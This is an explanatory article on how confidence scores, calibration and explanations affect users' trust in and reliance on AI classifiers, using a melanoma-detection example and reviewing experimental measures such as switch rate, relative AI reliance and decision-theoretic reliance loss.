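# How confidence scores and explanations affect users' trust in AI classifiers

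## Confidence scores, explanations and appropriate trust

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Many classifiers also show users a confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, an explanation of what in the input led to the answer, or both. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these additions lead users to trust the classifier more, and whether users then follow it in the cases where they should.

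A doctor might photograph a mole and run the picture through an image classifier. The screen shows "melanoma, 92%" and a heat map with a red patch over the mole's ragged left edge. Melanoma is a skin cancer that can kill if it spreads, but cutting out a harmless mole leaves the patient with a scar and an unpleasant week. The doctor has to decide whether to act on the classifier's answer, and both the number and the heat map are easy to misread.

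### Where the 92% comes from

Most image classifiers are neural networks, and the last thing such a network computes is one raw score per category. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. With K categories and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of category k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. These results are the class probabilities, and the largest usually serves as the confidence score. Suppose the doctor's classifier has three categories and produces these made-up scores.

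| Category | Score z | e^z | Probability | Probability if every score is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 4.0 | 54.6 | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary mole | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.2% | 18.6% |
| Harmless keratosis | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 9.7% |

The last column shows why 92% need not be the chance that the answer is right. Halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so the answer is still "melanoma", but the confidence score drops from 92% to 72%. A classifier that did this for every image would be right exactly as often as before. Both columns follow the softmax formula, but at most one can match how often such answers are right, and the formula doesn't determine which. Softmax also doesn't include a "none of these" option, so given a photograph of an insect bite, the classifier would still divide 100% among its three categories.

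Training tends to inflate confidence scores, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how. The usual training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true category, so it is 0.083 at 92% and 0.010 at 99%. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still reduce the penalty by widening the gaps between its scores. It does make mistakes on new images, and its scores for those are inflated too. Guo and colleagues observed this in a network learning to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

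### Calibration

A classifier has good calibration when its confidence scores match frequencies: among answers given with confidence p, a share p is right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the answer, Y for the true category and P̂ for the confidence score,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when rain follows on only 70% of those days. Such a model is overconfident, while one that is right more often than its scores imply is underconfident. Both terms describe a model's scores across many answers. A particular mole either is a melanoma or isn't, and a classifier's 92% confidence that it is one applies to the patient only to the extent that the patient resembles the cases used to check the scores.

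The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin b, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 skin images, which are grouped into two bins by confidence. In the upper bin, its confidence averages 95% and it gets 48 of 60 images right, or 80%. In the lower bin, its confidence averages 65% and it gets 24 of 40 right, or 60%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If a doctor sees a confidence score of 92%, that prediction falls in the upper bin, where only 80% of answers are right. The doctor can't learn this from the 0.11 alone,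 or tell whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. An accuracy of 70% in the lower bin would have given the same total.

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points on most of the image and text collections they tried. A 110-layer network on the 100-category photographs had an error of 16.5 points, against 4.9 for a small five-layer design from 1998. They also found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, chosen on images held back from training. (The halved scores in the table are the case T = 2.) It cut the 16.5 points to 1.3 without changing any answers. Simple corrections also work on small networks. Nizri and colleagues corrected their rain forecaster with isotonic regression, which learns a never-decreasing step function from the raw confidence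 score to the observed frequency. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%.

"Modern neural networks are overconfident" became the standard one-line summary of this work, and people still repeat it. For image classifiers it now looks too simple. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older network designs with three newer ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, and found that the newer ones erred the other way. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was right on 86.2% of images with a calibration error of 0.094, and it was underconfident. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an error of only 0.038. Temperature scaling brought ConvNeXt down to 0.016. (These figures do not line up exactly with those of 2017, because Hekler and colleagues used bins holding equal numbers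 of images where Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width.)

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on the degraded images a model may meet outside the laboratory. Hekler and colleagues tuned it on clean images, then tested it on images with blur, fog, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.018 at the second-worst level and 0.034 at the worst. Damage raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. This moves an underconfident model towards good calibration, but makes a model that has already been corrected overconfident.

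These results don't establish whether the doctor's 92% is too high or too low. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on medical images, including 10,015 photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, the ImageNet pattern did not hold. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. On damaged skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate in every design. A blurry photograph therefore makes both the classifier's answer and its confidence score less reliable for the doctor.

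Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can sort pictures into any list of categories a user writes. CLIP, the best-known family, scores how well each label fits the image, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. In a test on photographs of everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that one shared temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy. It worked less well for SigLIP, whose training scores each image-label pair separately, so the labels never compete. Some methods adjust CLIP to new images during use, which can distort its confidence scores. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested a correction that pulls the spread of the class probabilities back towards that of the unadjusted model. On four variants of ImageNet, this correction gave the lowest average calibration error for every adjustment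 method compared.

Chat-style models that accept images can also state a confidence in words, but a sentence such as "I am 95% sure" is generated as text rather than computed by a softmax over the categories. These stated confidences have been poorly calibrated. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) measured calibration errors above 0.25 in most settings for most of the models that were not built to reason over images, and these models tended to be overconfident. Models that do reason over images did better. The evidence is also limited, as *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes calibration as substantially less studied in these models than in other networks. A user who sees "92%" on a screen usually cannot tell which of these processes produced it.

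### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Good calibration alone would not help the doctor much. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence score of 70% and is right on 70% of them has zero calibration error. But its score is useless for deciding which answers to follow, because an obvious melanoma and a smudged freckle get the same number.

Another classifier might also be right on 70 cases in 100, but attach 65% confidence to each right answer and 60% to each wrong one. Its calibration would be very poor. Answers at 65% are always right and answers at 60% are always wrong, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.425. A bin wide enough to hold both values would reduce the error to 0.065, so the choice of bins matters a lot. Yet a user who had worked out the pattern could avoid every wrong answer by accepting those at 65% and rejecting those at 60%.

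This ability, called discrimination, is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. A common measure is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. The classifier that always reports 70% gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, while the one that reports 65% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones gets a perfect 1.

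Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a classifier is almost always right when its score is 65% and almost always wrong when its score is 60%, a designer can display those scores as "almost certainly right" and "almost certainly wrong", which gives users the information they need. Relabelling cannot help if the score is the same for every prediction. But if miscalibration isn't fixed, users may not benefit from good discrimination, because anyone who takes 65% and 60% at face value will see little difference between them.

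Discrimination and calibration both matter for the way people are supposed to use confidence scores. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) says that, in theory, people should rely on the classifier when its confidence is high and on their own judgement when it is low. That requires discrimination, because without it high-confidence predictions are no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. It also requires calibration, because the doctor has to compare the classifier's 92% with their own chance of being right about this mole.

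### Trust and reliance

The terms used to describe users' trust in classifiers come from earlier research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another person or a machine will help you get what you want when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Trust in a classifier is then the user's expectation that it will be right when it matters.

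Reliance is behaviour, here following the classifier's answer. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is in the middle of this chain and reliance is at the end, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. A doctor may trust the classifier but skip it because loading the picture takes five minutes and the waiting room is full. Another may have little trust in it but follow it anyway because they trust their own judgement of moles even less. A questionnaire about trust and a log of decisions can therefore give different results.

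Users can rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. A melanoma detector used on ordinary moles risks the same problem, because few of them are melanomas.

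When a classifier gives one answer at a time, researchers can apply these ideas to single decisions. Overreliance is following wrong advice, such as removing a harmless mole because the classifier labelled it melanoma. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, such as sending home a patient whose melanoma the classifier had caught. These labels can be unfair to users. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, 8 in 100 answers given with 92% confidence are wrong, and following those 8 counts as overreliance, although a doctor with no better information does well to follow all 100.

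### Appropriate trust

Trust is appropriate when it is high where the classifier is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the machine can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in the machine's ability produce only small differences in trust. A user's trust can therefore be at the right level on average but not differ between good answers and bad ones. Confidence scores can have the same problem, as when a classifier that is right 70% of the time reports 70% confidence in every answer.

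Many papers call the process of reaching appropriate trust "trust calibration". The phrase is unfortunate because model calibration is a separate matter. Users can entirely ignore the scores of a perfectly calibrated classifier. A systematic review co-written by Jonker and Tielman found no single definition of appropriate trust in the AI literature.

Lee and See's third property, specificity, separates trust in a system from trust in one of its outputs. A doctor who knows that the classifier is right on 85% of moles might trust it 85% on every mole. That is accurate for the system as a whole, but it doesn't help the doctor judge the result for a particular patient, whose photograph may be one of the blurred ones on which the classifier does badly. Trust with high "temporal" specificity, in Lee and See's terms, changes with the system's ability from moment to moment, and a confidence score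 on each answer is meant to make that possible.

Some of a user's trust in a classifier has little to do with the answer it gives. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, a 2021 study of a trained image classifier by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, uses a model with three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general attitude to technology. Situational trust varies with mood, workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from reputation and experience, including experience of the current system. Users bring this trust to any confidence score or explanation, so an enthusiast and a sceptic may respond differently to the same score of 92%.

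A display can raise users' trust in a classifier without making that trust more appropriate. Suppose a classifier answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who follows it 70% of the time, whether or not it is right, will follow 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. If a new display raises that rate to 90% for right and wrong answers alike, the total rises to 74. But the user is no better at spotting the classifier's mistakes and now follows 18 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 14. Another display might leave the user still following 70 answers, but with 68 right ones among them and only 2 wrong. The user would then make 86 correct decisions, more than the classifier's 80, with no change in average trust.

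In this example, raising trust in all of the classifier's predictions can bring a user's score to at most 80, the score of a user who always agrees. It does harm where the classifier is worse than the person. Lee and See therefore advised designers, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction for machine learning. They observed that showing people that a system has high accuracy makes them trust it more, but may not help them tell the cases they can trust from the ones they should not. They also called it deceptive to enhance trust in an inferior model.

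### Kinds of explanation

A heat map over a mole gives a doctor different information from a 92% confidence score. Lee and See sort what people know about a machine into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A confidence score is information about performance, while an explanation is information about process, from which the user has to infer whether the answer is right. A red patch on the mole's ragged edge shows where the classifier found its evidence, but the classifier can rely on that edge and still be wrong.

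Explanations can be global, describing a model's overall logic, or local, concerning a single answer. Most explanations that users see beside a prediction are local, and these come in a few forms.

- A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels that most affected the classifier's answer.
- A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a loan applicant's income or age, a share of the prediction.
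- An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the present one, with their correct categories.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the answer, such as a slightly higher income.
- A written explanation puts reasons for the answer into sentences.

Designers have hoped that such explanations, like a good confidence score, would help users judge how much to trust a classifier in each case. Zhang and colleagues describe how this could work with feature attributions. When the classifier's confidence is low, perhaps no feature stands out, so the explanation looks inconclusive and the user examines the case more closely. This requires uncertain predictions to have explanations that look inconclusive, and users to notice.

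## How experiments measure trust and its fit to reliability

To learn whether a confidence score or a heat map makes trust more appropriate, researchers need to know when users followed the classifier and when it was right. Knowing what each user would have answered alone also helps, but this is harder to find out. Experimenters handle this problem in different ways, and their choice limits the conclusions they can draw.

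### Experimental designs

In an answer-first design, the doctor examines the mole and records an answer, then sees the classifier's answer, then gives a final one. If the doctor's answer changes from "harmless" to "melanoma" along the way, the advice is the obvious cause. Psychologists devised this procedure to study how people take advice from each other, and it is now common in research on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. (They only included experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Many such measures require a first answer, so the share among all trust experiments is probably lower.)

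Asking participants for a first answer may change how they respond to the AI's. A doctor who has just called a mole harmless may want to defend that answer, and may also have noticed details they would have skipped with the AI's answer already on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw an algorithm's recommendation together with the case, while others answered first and then revised. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the data, reports that the original study found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives and false negatives. This is reassuring for experiments that ask for a first answer, but the evidence comes from a single task.

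Other experiments show the classifier's answer from the start, as a phone app would. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes one that a team at Johannes Kepler University Linz ran with photographs of mushrooms. Participants saw a trained neural network's ranking of likely species, then judged whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. This design is closer to ordinary use, and it is quicker because participants judge each case only once. But a user can give the same answer as the classifier without relying on it. If a user is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions and the classifier on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer on 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5% of questions even if the user never looks at the advice. Researchers can measure average unaided accuracy with a control group that works without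 the classifier, but they can't learn from it what a particular user would have said about a particular case.

In a delegation design, participants decide whether to use the classifier's answer before they see it. In the income-prediction experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2020 with a trained classifier, some participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to submit their own guess or the classifier's without seeing the classifier's. Zhang and colleagues consider this a stricter test of trust. A doctor who sees the answer "melanoma" can check it against the mole, and may accept it only because it matches what they already suspected. If the answer is hidden, the doctor has to rely on what they know about the classifier, such as its past performance or its confidence score for this mole. Delegation is therefore a good way to study whether users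 act on confidence scores. Researchers can learn little from it about how users react to a particular wrong answer, because users decide before seeing the answer.

Participants can also bet on the classifier's answers. They see an answer and stake money on its being right, so the experimenter gets a graded measure instead of a yes or no. Unfortunately the stake depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as their trust. At even odds, a stake of s on an answer that has a chance p of being right has an expected profit of

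$$ps - (1-p)s = (2p-1)s.$$

When participants bet at even odds that a classifier is right, someone who cares only about expected profit should stake the maximum if they think it is more likely right than wrong, and nothing if they think the opposite. A stake of half the maximum therefore reflects caution at least as much as belief. Experimenters can instead ask participants for the probability that the classifier is right and apply a quadratic penalty. A participant who reports r loses (1 − r)² if the classifier is right and r² if it is wrong, so their expected loss is smallest when they report the probability they believe. Neither method requires participants to solve the case themselves, so neither alone can show whether they would have done better without the classifier.

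### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask users about it. In a widely used questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about an automated system from 1 to 7. Some statements express confidence in the system and others express suspicion. Körber's 2019 questionnaire divides trust into parts, including how reliable the system seems, how well the user understands it and what the user thinks its developers intended.

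Many experimenters use a shorter questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge, with help from a text classifier, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and then to rate four statements. One was "I think I can trust the AI." Another, which fits a review classifier poorly, was about whether the AI would keep the participant's best interests in mind.

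A rating at the end of a session covers the whole system, so it can show that trust rose, but not whether users trusted the classifier's right answers more than its wrong ones. The Linz team asked about trust after every mushroom, which comes closer to measuring trust in single answers. But people who have to rate their trust every minute may think about it more than they otherwise would.

Ratings and behaviour are related, but not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated the AI higher also followed its advice more often (correlation 0.425), but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

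Self-reported trust and behavior can also diverge when an experimenter changes the display. Schemmer and colleagues showed one group only the classifier's answer and another group the answer with the influential words highlighted. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. Yet participants who saw highlighting corrected 38.9% of their mistakes after correct advice, compared with 29.6% for the other group, although this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that highlighting had no effect. The Linz team repeated their online study of 410 people with 328 visitors to an art festival in 2021. Explanations again led to more correct decisions, but some of the results on self-reported trust did not replicate.

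Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, explain why behaviour is also a poor substitute for a questionnaire. People may follow a model they don't trust, or agree with it by coincidence, and time pressure and the risks of the task affect behaviour. Papantonis and Belle object that recent studies measure how often people follow a model and call the result "trust". This seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it does not make the behavioural figures useless.

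 If the question is whether patients get the right treatment, what the doctor does matters more than how the doctor feels about the software.

### Switch rate and agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the classifier's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the classifier's answer. Suppose a doctor and a classifier independently give the same answer on 70 of 100 moles. If the doctor then ignores the classifier, the agreement rate is 70% and the switch rate is zero. If the doctor instead adopts the classifier's answer in 15 of the 30 disagreements, the agreement rate rises to 85% and the switch rate to 50%. Zhang and colleagues preferred the switch rate because it counts only deliberate changes of mind.

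To measure the switch rate, an experiment must record participants' answers before showing them the model's advice, so experiments that show advice from the start cannot measure it. In a delegation design, participants don't know whether they disagree with the model, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the switch rate as the share of all trials in which participants delegated the decision. This rate is not comparable with one calculated only from trials in which participants knew they disagreed with the model.

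Neither rate depends on whether the user or the classifier was right, which is a serious limitation. For example, two users might each disagree with a classifier on 30 yes-or-no questions, with the classifier right on 20 of them and the user right on 10.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches where the classifier is right (20 cases) | 15 | 10 |
| Switches where the user is right (10 cases) | 0 | 5 |
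| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Net gain in correct answers | 15 | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 50% |

Both users switch in 15 of 30 cases. User A gains a correct answer every time, while User B gains 10 correct answers and loses 5. User B would have done as well on average by tossing a coin for each disagreement.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

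Schemmer and colleagues proposed the measures in the last two rows of the table to tell such users apart. Relative AI reliance is how often the user corrects a wrong initial answer after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps a correct initial answer after receiving wrong advice.

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

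$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Both measures leave out cases where the user and the classifier agreed from the start. If a doctor diagnoses melanoma, the classifier gives the same diagnosis and the doctor keeps it, the record doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the classifier or on their own judgment.

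Older measures do count cases in which the user had already made the same mistake as the classifier, which can change the results a lot. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 25 yes-or-no questions. Working alone, a user gets 10 of them wrong and 15 right. After seeing the classifier's answers, the user keeps the 10 wrong answers and switches to the wrong answer on 5 of the other 15. The older method counts 15 cases of overreliance in 25, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues would count 5 in 15, or 33%, because the user made the other 10 mistakes without the classifier. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies used the older approach and ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues, so comparing rates of overreliance across papers requires checking the denominator.

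Researchers also need to read the two measures together. Someone who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero, and someone who never switches has the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, a person who switches at random 30% of the time scores about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 100% in all these cases, and only a higher sum indicates that the user switches more readily when the advice is right.

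In the hotel-review experiment, relative AI reliance without highlighting was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched at almost the same rate after right advice (29.6%) as after wrong advice (28.1%), which suggests they were mostly just reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, people switched after 38.9% of the right advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, which is some evidence, though not strong, that they could tell the two apart. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found even more reluctance among 223 dermatologists, whose relative AI reliance was 10% and relative self-reliance 86%.

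Correcting many wrong answers and keeping many right ones doesn't prove that users can judge the classifier, either. A doctor whose doubts are well placed will do both by switching to the classifier's answer whenever they feel unsure. That skill is useful, but it depends on knowing their own limits rather than the classifier's.

A display can raise one of the two measures while lowering the other, which a single score would obscure. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar past cases raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions alone, meaning that users corrected more of their own mistakes. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning that users gave up more of their right answers.

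*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates how a combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at spotting mistakes. Adding written explanations increased the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

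Some researchers also count cases where the user and classifier agree. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that credits users for becoming more confident when they and the classifier are both right, or less confident when both are wrong. This captures a benefit that Schemmer's measures miss. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a correct diagnosis may act on it sooner after a second opinion. But a user who becomes more confident after every agreement will also earn credit whenever both are right, without having judged whether the classifier was correct.

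Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of error separately. For "automation bias", they took the cases where the user was right at first and divided the odds of accepting wrong advice by the odds of rejecting it. For "conservatism bias", they took the cases where the user was wrong at first and divided the odds of rejecting right advice by the odds of accepting it. For either measure, a value above 1 means that the error is more common than the correct response. These comparisons are much the same as relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, but on a different scale.

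### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

All of these measures score a decision by how it turned out, even if it was sensible at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues used decision theory to try to fix this, comparing users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

They start from the switch rate, which they call the reliance level. They then work out four scores:

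- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the classifier or never following it.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case between the user's first answer and the classifier's.
- The restricted benchmark, Rₘ, is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who has to switch exactly as often as the user did.
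- The user's actual score is U.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo, Wu and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - U}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. (Discrimination here is a user's ability to tell cases apart, not a property of the model's confidence scores.)

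For users A and B, always following the classifier would get 20 of the 30 disagreements right and never following it would get 10, so the baseline is 20. If we assume for now that a perfect observer could always tell who was right, the benchmark is 30, with a switch rate of 20 in 30, or 67%. Both users switched in only 15 cases. With 15 switches, a user could get at most 25 right, by making 15 correct switches and keeping the 10 answers that were already right.

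Both users therefore have a reliance loss of (30 − 25) / 10 = 0.5. User A scored 25 and has no discrimination loss. User B scored 15, so B's discrimination loss is (25 − 15) / 10 = 1.0. User B would have done better by following the classifier every time. Advice to trust the classifier more would be reasonable for A, but B's bigger problem is choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

The assumption of a perfect observer is generous. Suppose the only useful clue is a confidence score, which is high in 18 of the disagreements and low in 12. The classifier is right in 15 of the high-score cases and 5 of the low-score ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the classifier only when the score is high, getting 15 + 7 = 22 right. The most anyone could expect to gain over the baseline falls from 10 answers to 2. The ideal decision-maker also follows three wrong high-score answers, which case-by-case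 measures would count as overreliance but this framework treats as bad luck.

The benchmark is hard to calculate in a real experiment. Every hotel review is different, so researchers must decide which reviews are alike before they can measure how often the classifier is right on "reviews like this one". Guo, Wu and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the benchmark by treating each outcome as predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main figures use the upper limit, which gives the largest estimate of the room for improvement, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

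A reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues shows why it is useful to separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions. It used a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice, and explanations did not improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues agreed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, a general warning to be more sceptical would not have helped much, but a display that marked the doubtful answers might have.

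### Design choices that can produce a result

An experiment can mislead even when its measure is sound. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) is the best-known example. It too used hotel reviews, and it showed participants the classifier's advice from the start. The classifier was right on 87% of reviews, while people working alone were right on 51.1%, which is no better than guessing. Each version of the display had 80 participants. People got 61.9% right when they saw only the classifier's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw a heat map over the influential words. Explanations also increased trust, which Lai and Tan measured as the share of the classifier's answers that people followed.

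Zhang and colleagues pointed out that with a gap of 87% to 51%, anything that makes people follow the classifier more will make them more accurate. The arithmetic is simple. If a classifier is right on a share q of yes-or-no questions and a user agrees with it on a share a, regardless of whether it is right, the user's accuracy is

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With q at 87%, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.74 points of accuracy. People who saw the heat map followed 78.7% of the classifier's answers. They scored 72.5%, and would have scored 71.2% if they had chosen at random which answers to follow. Nearly all of their accuracy could therefore have come from how often they agreed, rather than from judging when to agree. A heat map that highlighted random words also raised agreement, to 73.4%, which is hard to explain as better judgement.

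In their own analysis, Guo, Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than apart. Following the classifier every time would have outperformed the participants in every version of the display, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from also having the human answers. They also found that people who were told the classifier's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw the heat map, a difference that Zhang and colleagues do not mention in their criticism.

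Lai and Tan acknowledged that the performance gap limits how far their results generalise. They were asking how to improve human accuracy on a task people do very badly. Their experiment answers that question, but it can't show that explanations make trust more appropriate.

Zhang and colleagues chose a task where the gap was smaller, with people right on 65% of trials and the model on 75%. The model was 84% accurate on ordinary test data. They lowered its accuracy by drawing equal numbers of trials from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see more low-confidence predictions. Many experimenters lower accuracy in a similar way, because a classifier that rarely errs gives them few errors to study. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, and did not tell participants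 how well it performed.

The way an experimenter adds errors affects whether confidence scores stay calibrated. Drawing equally from each band of confidence preserves calibration, so answers given with 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time. Selecting cases by whether the classifier was right distorts it. If a calibrated classifier were 86% accurate and an experimenter resampled its answers until half were wrong, answers with a score of 92% would be right only about 65% of the time. This did not affect the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, which did not display scores. Adding errors may also be unfair to participants, who can sensibly assume that a working classifier is usually right. When half the advice is wrong, that assumption looks like overreliance.

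Scripted advice gives the experimenter even more control. Fregosi and colleagues wrote the AI's answers to 20 logic puzzles themselves, making 10 right and 10 wrong. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles, so the AI was again much more accurate than the participants, despite being wrong half the time. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the first three came with no wrong or misleading advice, to keep participants from dismissing the system early. Using the same sequence for everyone makes participants easy to compare, but the error-free start builds in a favourable first impression. Invented mistakes also may not resemble those of a real classifier, which tend to occur on blurry or unusual images that a user could learn to recognise. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI.

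Feedback strongly affects what participants can learn. Zhang and colleagues told people after every trial whether they and the model had been right, in addition to giving them 20 practice trials. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews. A doctor who removes a mole has to wait for the laboratory result, and may never learn whether sending another patient home was right. Experiments with instant feedback may therefore show users adjusting to a classifier faster than they would in practice.

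Stakes in these experiments are usually low. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a correct final answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Over 40 trials, a participant who raised their accuracy from 65% to 75% would have earned an extra 28 cents. Some participants will still think hard, out of pride or interest, but others will answer with little thought. The mushroom studies described a more vivid danger, a stew of death caps, but it was hypothetical.

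Small samples make it hard to interpret a finding of no effect. Zhang and colleagues divided 72 people into eight conditions of nine and tested explanations on another nine. Schemmer and colleagues had about 100 people per group, and their estimates of relative AI reliance had a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With nine people per group and the same variation between individuals, the standard error would be about 10 points, and a 20-point gap between two groups could easily be chance. Zhang's participants each made more decisions, which reduces the noise somewhat, but finding no effect of explanations in nine people is still weak evidence that there is none.

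Larger samples are now normal, with an average of about 309 participants in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but most participants are still novices. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. A novice judging hotel reviews has little reason to prefer their own opinion to the classifier's, unlike a dermatologist with years of training who is examining a mole.

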